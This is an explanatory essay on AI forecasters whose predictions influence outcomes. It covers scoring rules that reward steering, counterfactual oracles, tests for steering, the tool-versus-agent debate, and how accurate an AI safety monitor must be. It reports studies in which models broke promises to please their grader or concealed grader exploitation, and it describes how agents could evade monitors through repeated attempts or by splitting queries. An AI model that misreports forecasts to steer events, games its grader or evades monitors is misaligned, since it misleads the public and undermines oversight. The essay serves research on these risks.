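| No forecast | 20% | – |
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 20% | 15% | 0.13 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

Two of these forecasts, 10% and 50%, become accurate if the newspaper announces them. Both are honest and perfectly calibrated, but 10% has a much better expected score. A system that maximizes its score and foresees its own influence will therefore forecast 10%, making that the true probability.

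An expected Brier score is the sum of the event's uncertainty, which is *q*(1 − *q*) if its chance is *q*, and the squared difference between the forecast and *q*. An ordinary forecaster can reduce only the second term. A forecaster that influences the event can also reduce the uncertainty, which is smallest when the event is nearly certain or nearly impossible. In this case the system's preference happens to suit depositors. But if forecasting 95% also made the chance 95%, the expected score would be about 0.05, and the system would announce 95% rather than 10%, even though doing so would almost certainly ruin the bank.

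The system can improve its score further by misreporting the risk. If it announces 0%, the chance of a run falls to 5%, and the expected score is 0.05. The forecast is five percentage points too low, but calming depositors improves the score by more than the error worsens it.

### Forecasts that come true

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Such a prediction is *performatively stable* if no other prediction would have fitted the resulting outcomes better, and *performatively optimal* if it gets the best possible score once its influence on those outcomes is included.

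A probability forecast is stable when it is a *fixed point*, meaning that the announced probability equals the chance that results from announcing it. In the table, 10% and 50% are fixed points, but 0% scores better than either.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a better scoring rule could solve the problem. The bank example is adapted from one in that paper, in which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each turn out to be accurate once made. Forecasts of 10% and 90% get equally good Brier scores, so a system choosing between them would have no reason to favour the safer bank.

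When a forecast can affect the outcome, there is a proof that every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes rewards a false forecast over the only one that would come true. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people respond, the best-scoring forecast almost never exactly matches the probabilities that result from it, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast's average error was about as large as moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another.

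For a yes-or-no question scored with the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most the strength of its influence on the outcome times its distance from 50%. If raising the forecast by ten points raises the chance of a yes by two, the strength is 0.2, and a best-scoring forecast of 20% can be wrong by up to six points.

For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make this error arbitrarily small, provided the influence is limited. But such a rule has to penalise mistakes far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with it might forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. The rule also still favours some fixed points over others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) finds simple rules that discourage manipulation,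 but in a model that also includes audits.

Calibration tests can catch only some of this behaviour. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasts are performatively stable if they are calibrated, across a rich enough set of cases, to the outcomes they bring about. A calibration test on many similar banks would therefore expose a system that announced a 0% chance of a run when 5% of them suffered runs, but not one that chose to announce 10% rather than 50% when either forecast would have matched the resulting rate of runs.

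### Rewarding only forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, which gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After it answers, a random process occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic program waits for the outcome and scores the forecast. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. It therefore has nothing to gain from influencing its readers.

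A predictor trained only on hidden forecasts learns to predict what happens when nobody sees the forecast, so its published forecasts can be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. One company would have made a profit of 6 without a forecast, but it made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6, because the prediction influenced investors and customers. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. A public prediction of 10.5 would have come true for that company, but training didn't reward the network for finding it.

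For the bank, a counterfactual oracle would answer 20%, and the chance would fall to 15% once the newspaper printed that answer. The 20% is the right number for a regulator who wants to know what will happen if nobody acts, but not for a depositor, who faces the 15% chance after the answer is printed. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true.

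The design also restricts what people can ask. If someone wants to know whether a treatment works, they have to run the trial even when the answer is hidden, or the program can't score the prediction. They also must not ask another oracle the same question when the answer is hidden, because the original oracle might predict this and forecast a world in which people read the other oracle's answer.

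### Asking about each possible announcement

Another option is to ask the predictor what would happen if the newspaper announced a particular number. An honest predictor's answers would reproduce the table, and a separate person or program would choose what to publish. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI design gives that choice to the surrounding code, which must follow written criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted harm. If no forecast would come true, the code can choose the one with the smallest error.

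A user can also ask for a separate forecast for each way people might respond. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives an example from the Covid pandemic. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. No single forecast can be right, because officials prevent the infections if the forecast is high and allow them if it is low. But "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the officials decide.

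This works only if the forecast affects infections solely through the officials' decision. If people also stay at home because they read the forecast, the problem returns. Ordinary scoring can also fail, because some conditional forecasts are never checked.

One solution in the paper is to score only the forecast's error, not the uncertainty of the event. Both 10% and 50% would then get a perfect score, so the system would have no reason to prefer either. But estimating the error requires more than one outcome. If two similar banks get the same forecast *r* and their outcomes *y*₁ and *y*₂ are independent, with the same chance *q* of a run, then (*r* − *y*₁)(*r* − *y*₂) has an expected value of (*r* − *q*)². This formula can't be used for a single bank, which has only one outcome.

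### Answering with a set

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* argues that the real danger arises when an oracle can choose between several correct answers, because it could learn to use that choice to get outcomes it prefers. The paper proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule. Whether readers act on the whole set or any part of it, the resulting probability must lie within the set. Every probability in the set must also be one that could result in this way. The oracle reports the smallest set that meets both conditions.

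In simple cases where the oracle has to answer with an interval, the interval runs from the chance without a forecast to the fixed point that people would reach by repeatedly asking for an updated number. For the bank, the numbers go from 20% to 15%, then 12.5%, and eventually to 10%, so the oracle would answer "10% to 20%".

Such answers can be vague or incomplete. In the paper's main example, a founder asks about the chance that her startup will succeed. Without a forecast, the chance is 40%, but forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if announced. The rule gives a set from 10% to about 26%, plus a few scattered values up to 40%, and leaves out 80% and 90%. A variant that includes every such forecast gives 10% to 90%, which tells the founder very little. The method also requires the system to know how people would react to answers that nobody has announced, and the paper leaves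 open how to estimate this.

### What different training signals reward

These remedies change what the system reports, but developers can also avoid rewarding influence by scoring only its answers to past questions. This is the main practical attraction of consequence invariance.

Scoring live, published forecasts may reward influence over outcomes, depending on how training uses the scores. Oesterheld and colleagues show that one common method moves each forecast towards the observed outcome and treats that outcome as fixed. Suppose a system announces 20% for many similar banks and 15% of them suffer runs. Training lowers its forecasts until they match the results at 10%. It doesn't push them down to 0%, because the method ignores the calming effect that a lower forecast would have on depositors.

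Other methods test different forecasts and reinforce whichever score best, so they would tend to favor announcing 0% over announcing 10%. The safer method gives up this advantage, which can be large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable prediction can score arbitrarily worse than the optimal one.

Selecting among models can bring back the incentive to steer, even if each model learns by the safer method. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a small test in which a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero. The most accurate prediction is zero for both, but predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other vary less at the next step. Learners that used ordinary training passed by predicting zero. Many failed when an outer program repeatedly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best.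 In a simulated news recommender, adding the same program made users' interests change earlier, faster and by larger amounts.

Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the small tests but not in the news recommender.

A company that keeps whichever version of its forecaster scores best on live questions does something similar, but more slowly. This is harmless for a question like whether a swimmer will keep a world record, because the forecast doesn't affect the answer. It matters much more for widely read forecasts of bank runs or elections.

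Trading profit rewards results most directly. Suppose a system buys, at 20 cents each, 10,000 contracts that pay $1 if the bank suffers a run. It gains $8,000 if there is a run and loses $2,000 if there isn't, so it would benefit from publishing an alarming forecast after buying. The models that traded on Kalshi and Polymarket had far less opportunity to do this, because their accounts were small and they weren't advising the public. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that prices settle close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight in the market.

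### A goal inside the predictor

Training only on past questions removes the reward for influence, but it might still produce a system that would use influence if it had any. For example, one program might work out the probability of an event and report it, while another estimates how well every possible answer would score and reports the highest-scoring one. Under a proper scoring rule, both programs give the same answers to past questions. Their answers differ only when an answer can affect the outcome, so testing them on past questions cannot distinguish them.

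In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that best meet some objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching, because its designer did the searching. Many neural networks don't search either, but the general problem the paper describes is that training could produce one that does.

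The objective of that search may match the developers' intentions only during training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors, it might go to red objects instead, because it had learned to look for red things. They present this as a possibility and say the conditions that produce such systems are poorly understood.

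Training on past questions may not produce the second program, because comparing the scores of possible answers takes extra computation and gives no better forecasts than reporting the probability directly. The risk may be greater in a predictor that also has to plan its research, since it already needs some kind of search, although searching for evidence is different from searching for an answer that will have a desired effect.

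The best evidence that training can make models pursue their own score comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training, before any safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the *grader*, the automated process that scores its work, rewards finishing tasks, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned that the grader rewards honesty, while the leaders want tasks finished.

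Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, models also tended to side with the grader more as training went on, although the trend varied between tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, describes how they checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please a user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model favoured.

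These models had all learned to complete tasks, so none was a pure predictor, and the study did not test whether they would distort a forecast to influence an event. It shows that training for ability can, as a side effect, give a model goals concerning its grader. This is relevant to AI forecasters that run on general-purpose models with similar training, but much less relevant to a system that has learned only from past records.

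The strongest evidence that a predictor has an inner goal would be a process inside the network that compares possible answers by their effects and controls which one the network gives. Finding that the network represents plans would not be enough, since it needs to represent other people's plans to predict what they will do. Behaviour can provide indirect evidence, such as errors that repeatedly favour the same outcome and appear only when the forecast can affect it, but a single bad forecast shows very little.

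### Tests for steering

Testers can check for steering by asking the same question twice, saying once that a newspaper will publish the answer and once that nobody will see it. If the question is about a bank run, publication affects the chance of a run, so an honest predictor could reasonably answer 20% in private and 10% in public. A difference between the two answers therefore does not prove steering. It is better to begin with questions that publication can't affect, such as next week's rainfall, where any consistent difference is a fault. For bank runs, testers would also have to compare published forecasts with what happened afterwards.

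The rainfall comparison is quick because testers don't have to wait for the weather. If the gap between the two answers has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, 100 questions are enough to detect an average shift of about five points. But steering on a few important questions might not show up in the average, and a predictor might steer only where it has influence. The test also fails if the predictor doesn't believe what the testers say. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised statements about graders as tests, so they changed the models' beliefs through training instead. Testers could do the same with two copies of a predictor, teaching only one that the public reads its forecasts.

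**Testers can change who gains from an outcome** without changing its probability. In one version of the question, the predictor's developer has made a small private bet that the bank will survive, and in the other, a competitor has made the bet. The forecasts should be the same. Who gains must not affect the bank's chances. If a wealthy owner had a lot to lose, for example, the predictor would have good reason to change its forecast, because the owner might rescue the bank.

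This test would miss a system that announces 0% to improve its Brier score, because that system would announce 0% whichever company benefits. It would also miss any preference about something the testers didn't vary.

Testers can check whether a predictor's answers to related questions are consistent. For example, a bank run followed by a government rescue can't be more likely than a bank run, so a predictor that gives the run 0% and the run with a rescue 4% has contradicted itself. Testers should ask such questions in separate sessions so that the predictor can't adjust one answer to fit another. Most contradictions will be ordinary mistakes, so testers should look for errors that favour the same outcome. If Bengio and colleagues are right that serious harm requires many coordinated errors, testers would have many chances to notice the pattern.

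A predictor could still pass by lowering all its forecasts about the bank consistently. It would also pass if it announced 10% and never mentioned that a forecast of 50% would have been accurate too, if announced, because 10% and every related answer would be accurate. Asking the predictor what would happen if the newspaper announced 50% could reveal that it had a choice between the two forecasts, but only if it answered honestly.

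Testers can estimate how much these methods miss by trying them on a predictor with a known bias. To help researchers test their auditing methods, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a language model that exploits flaws in the systems that score it and conceals that it does so. Testers could similarly train a predictor to announce whichever forecast makes an event most certain, and count how often each test catches it. A test that misses this planted bias would probably miss a subtler one that arose by accident in training.

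## Keeping a predictor non-agentic in use

Even a predictor that shows no sign of steering in any test could later become part of an agent if someone connects it to a scaffold. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such agents to future work. The predictor will therefore stay non-agentic only if its owners have good reasons to keep it that way, or if someone can stop them from changing it.

### Tools and agents

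In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on giving future AI safe goals. He objected in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user.

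In Karnofsky's description, a tool works out which action would best achieve some aim and then explains that action to a person. An agent does the same calculation but carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can build a tool by replacing the instruction to carry out the action with an instruction to explain it. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work this way by default, because nearly all existing software could already work this way.

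Some people had told Karnofsky that a tool would need to collect data, which is itself a kind of action. He suggested giving it a fixed set of data and perhaps a few safe ways to get more, such as a search engine, and relaxing these limits as people gained experience. LawZero's design handles search in much the same way. Others had told him that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of safe goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

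Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), arguing that "show the user a plan" is harder to program than it sounds in English. The program has to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of the plans it considers, find a good one without checking every possible plan, and explain it. If it chooses its explanation for the effect on the user, it might tell them something false to get them to act in the way it scores highest.

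Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the advice. A chess computer's reason for a move is a search through billions of possible continuations, and a doctor can't tell by reading a DNA sequence whether the resulting protein will cure cancer. He added that most software already acts without human approval, such as when cars adjust their fuel mix or trading programs place orders within microseconds.

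Gwern made two further arguments in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, one of them about speed. If human approval takes a share *h* of the total time, faster software can speed up the system by a factor of at most 1/*h*. For example, if a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, better software can make the system at most twice as fast. Competitors who remove the person don't have this limit.

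Gwern also argues that agents make better predictors, because they can choose what to learn from and how long to think. Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point to within a thousandth of the possible range. It needs roughly 1,000 measurements at random temperatures, but only about ten if it can choose each temperature, because each measurement can then halve the remaining range. Gwern also cites the Go program AlphaGo, which began by predicting the moves in human games but became superhuman by playing against itself.

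An agent can always choose not to act, so Gwern concludes that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. The argument is sound if "good" means capable and the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. It doesn't show that the agent would be as easy to trust as the tool, and Gwern accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents.

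### What has happened since

The argument about speed has held up well. No team of people could have approved each step taken by the thousands of agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions another case, in which AI helped move a 500,000-line program to a new programming language in under two weeks.

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect the economic pressure for autonomy to grow. Any task that still requires a person becomes a bottleneck, which gives companies more reason to automate it. They conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold each year. Suppose an AI system does a job for $90 and a person checks it for $10. After two years at that rate, the system's work would cost less than $6, and the check would have risen from 10% of the total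 cost to 64%.

Yudkowsky's worry about checking has proved right for some subjects but not others. Nobody can read the whole computer proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced in November, but Williams reported that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with proof-checking programs. When software can verify an answer, people can safely use advice they don't understand. No program exists that can verify a business strategy or a foreign policy.

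Karnofsky was right that developers can leave out the execution step, since a company can run a language model without tools and just read its answers. But today's models also learn from rewards for pleasing people and completing tasks, and removing a model's tools doesn't undo that training. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the broader claim that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. Højmark and colleagues' tests of o3 suggest that a model can keep trying to please its grader in new situations. It could do this through advice alone. So leaving out execution produces a tool in Karnofsky's sense only if training has not already produced an agent.

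The evidence on learning is weaker. Language models get much of their knowledge from predicting text they did not choose, before any reinforcement learning. Search improved forecasts on FABENCH, but a program that chooses what to read is far from one that decides for itself how to act in the world. Genewein and colleagues think AI is plausibly already producing better training data for its successors, which would support Gwern's view. A fair test would give two predictors equal computing power and let only one choose its data. Nobody appears to have published such a test at the scale of the best current models.

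### Forecasters for hire

Companies already sell forecasts from systems with many agentic parts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of FutureSearch's system. The blog's author asked it how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7%, cited 212 sources and charged $8, whereas a team of human superforecasters could take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, though this agreement doesn't show that any of them is right.

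Some of these companies also trade. Preseen's founder told the blog's author that its system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. At $8 each, a company would have to sell 250,000 forecasts to take in $2 million. With fair bets, the chance of multiplying a stake 57,000-fold is at most one in 57,000, so luck is an unlikely explanation if the account is accurate. However, many people trade on Kalshi, and those who lose money are less likely to talk about their results at conferences.

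Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best AI forecasters are roughly as good as the best people, and attributes their trading profits partly to speed. A person may need hours to find and study one mispriced contract, while a system can bet on hundreds of markets a week. This fits Gwern's argument, because the extra money comes from acting on forecasts that are no better than a person's. But Preseen's founder also said that it could not repeat the result, because it had already made the easiest profits and competitors now had similar systems. As trading profits shrink, selling forecasts becomes relatively more attractive.

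### From predictor to safe agent

LawZero itself plans to build an agent. Bengio named safe agents as a later aim in *Introducing LawZero*, and he described the steps in an interview Wiblin recorded in April 2026. LawZero would first build the predictor, then use it to check the actions of other companies' agents, and finally turn it into an agent. His reason, he told 80,000 Hours, was that "what the world is demanding and building are these agents that have goals".

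The last step requires only one more query to the predictor. The safety check already uses the predictor to estimate how likely each proposed action is to cause harm, so the software only has to add a query for the action most likely to achieve the user's goal safely. One critic of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly argues that a classifier becomes an agent as soon as someone labels its outputs "moves".

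The critic is right that the same network can serve both purposes, but how developers trained it still matters. In LawZero's agent, people would write the goal in ordinary code, where others could read and change it. An agent that learned from rewards may have goals that nobody wrote. LawZero's version could therefore be safer than other agents, even though it would no longer only predict.

A badly chosen goal would still be dangerous, even with an honest predictor. Bengio and colleagues concede that defining harm well enough to withstand a system that searches for loopholes would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI. Bengio said in the interview that the mathematics behind the Predictor's guarantees extends to agents, but the July paper does not include this extension. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic versions as current research.

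A predictor might itself recommend being turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that if someone asks an AI for the best plan, the AI is one of the resources the plan can use. A manager who asks how to shorten delays in ordering parts might be told that the system should place the orders. The system could give that answer without any hidden goal, simply because it is correct.

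### Uses that could last

A predictor is most likely to stay non-agentic where faster decisions are worth little. Suppose a company takes one month to decide on a factory and two years to build it. If software made the decision instantly, the project would take 24 months instead of 25, a saving of 4%. The managers would gain far more from a better forecast of demand than from handing the decision to software.

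When experiments take months, letting researchers choose which hypotheses to test also adds little delay. A predictor could estimate how likely each of 50 drug candidates is to work, and researchers could decide which to test. LawZero expects its system to help researchers in medicine, climate science and cybersecurity. Keeping the decision with researchers would be harder if laboratories automated their experiments, because that decision would then account for more of the delay.

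A predictor that doesn't trade also has a commercial advantage, because customers have less reason to be suspicious of its forecasts. A company that bets on elections can profit by publishing a misleading forecast, while one that only sells forecasts depends more on its reputation for accuracy, much as an auditor does.

LawZero's first planned product is the safety check. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero wants to attach it to other companies' models and hopes to work with companies such as Cohere. A predictor used this way doesn't compete with agents, and demand for it should grow as companies use more agents. But it has to be extremely accurate about rare events.

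### How accurate a safety check must be

Suppose an agent proposes a million actions, of which 100 would cause serious harm. A check that catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones would let one harmful action through and block 9,999 harmless ones. Only about 1% of the blocked actions would be harmful. For half of them to be harmful, the check would have to wrongly block no more than about one harmless action in 10,000.

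Calibration alone would be useless here. If 0.01% of actions were harmful, a check that gave every action a 0.01% chance of harm would be perfectly calibrated, but it could only block every action or none.

The right threshold depends on the stakes. If a typical action earns $10 and the harm would cost $10 million, the agent should proceed only when the chance of harm is below one in a million. Past results can hardly confirm a forecast that low, because it would take about three million similar actions without any harm to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below one in a million. Testers would have to rely partly on planted examples, which may differ from real attacks.

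A predictor that is weaker than the agent it checks can fail in two ways. It may assign a low probability of harm to a harmful action whose effects it can't detect, such as hiding a flaw in a long program. Or it may register high uncertainty and block the action, which is safer but also blocks useful work and gives the customer a reason to loosen the threshold. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a safety check needs less computing power than the agent because it specialises in harm. That is plausible for familiar dangers, but recognising a new kind of cyberattack may take nearly as much skill as inventing it.

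A small weakness in the check matters much more when an agent can try repeatedly. If each version of a harmful plan has a 1% chance of getting past the check, and the chances are independent, an agent that tries 100 versions has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Stopping the agent after three attempts cuts this to about 3%. An agent that learns from each refusal could do better than these figures, and Bengio considers the fully adversarial case hopeless. He proposes training the agent and the check as one network, and keeping the agent from exploiting areas where the check is unreliable. This approach isn't possible when the check is added to another company's agent.

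A weak monitor may still be useful if it is independent. Wiblin said in the interview that Anthropic had its model Mythos monitor itself because other models were worse at it. A model with a hidden goal might approve its own bad actions, but a separately built predictor would not have that goal. A company could therefore require both the model and the predictor to approve each action.

Blocking an action also has to leave things in a safe state. An agent that has moved half of a hospital's records should not simply stop. Bengio and colleagues say agents need a cautious default to fall back on. They also suggest setting a total limit on added risk and dividing it among the actions, so many small risks can't add up to a large one.

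### What someone would have to restrict

Keeping a predictor non-agentic requires controlling more than the network. The table lists the main restrictions, most of which follow from LawZero's design or from the ways of turning a predictor into an agent.

| What to restrict | Who could enforce it | How a breach might show |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: no long series that compares possible actions | The company that runs the predictor | Logs contain thousands of questions that differ only in the action |
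| Tools: search and calculation only, with answers going to people | The company and outside auditors | Network records show emails, purchases or changes to other systems |
| Access: the trained network stays on the company's servers | The company, or a government that licenses it | Large unexplained data transfers |
| Retraining: past records only, with no reward for the effects of answers | The company and auditors who can read the training code | The network in use differs from the one auditors approved |
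| Surrounding code: written rules for what to release | Auditors or a regulator | The system releases answers that the rules forbid |

The limit on questions is the hardest to enforce. A safety check also involves asking about thousands of actions, so its logs would look much like an agent's. To distinguish the two, auditors would have to see whether the questions were about the harm an action might do or its chance of success. A customer could also spread the questions over many accounts, or have a person type in the agent's questions and pass back the answers.

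Memory is another weak point. Bengio and colleagues design the Predictor to keep nothing from one question to the next, which makes it harder for a faulty network to pursue a plan over time. But surrounding code that saves each answer and includes it in the next question would restore that memory, and an audit of the network alone would not reveal this.

Controlling access to the network matters most, because the other restrictions depend on it. Anyone with a copy can remove the safety check, add tools and retrain the network on their own computers, where the original company has no logs. A company that lets anyone download its network gives up all these controls.

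The company best placed to enforce the restrictions could also earn more by dropping them. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that competition makes companies and countries take risks they would otherwise avoid. He argues that a safe method that performed equally well would be in companies' commercial interest and easier for governments to require. But he accepts that someone could still deliberately remove the safety check, so he wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others.

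This is close to Karnofsky's answer in 2012, that the solution to reckless developers is to stop them. Stopping them may be a long way off. Astral Codex Ten asked the two commercial forecasters about one version, a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. The blog's author, who supports such a treaty, set the forecasts aside because AI forecasters have not proved themselves on questions this unusual. A single country could begin with less, for example by requiring companies to log questions and tool use and to let auditors confirm which network is running.
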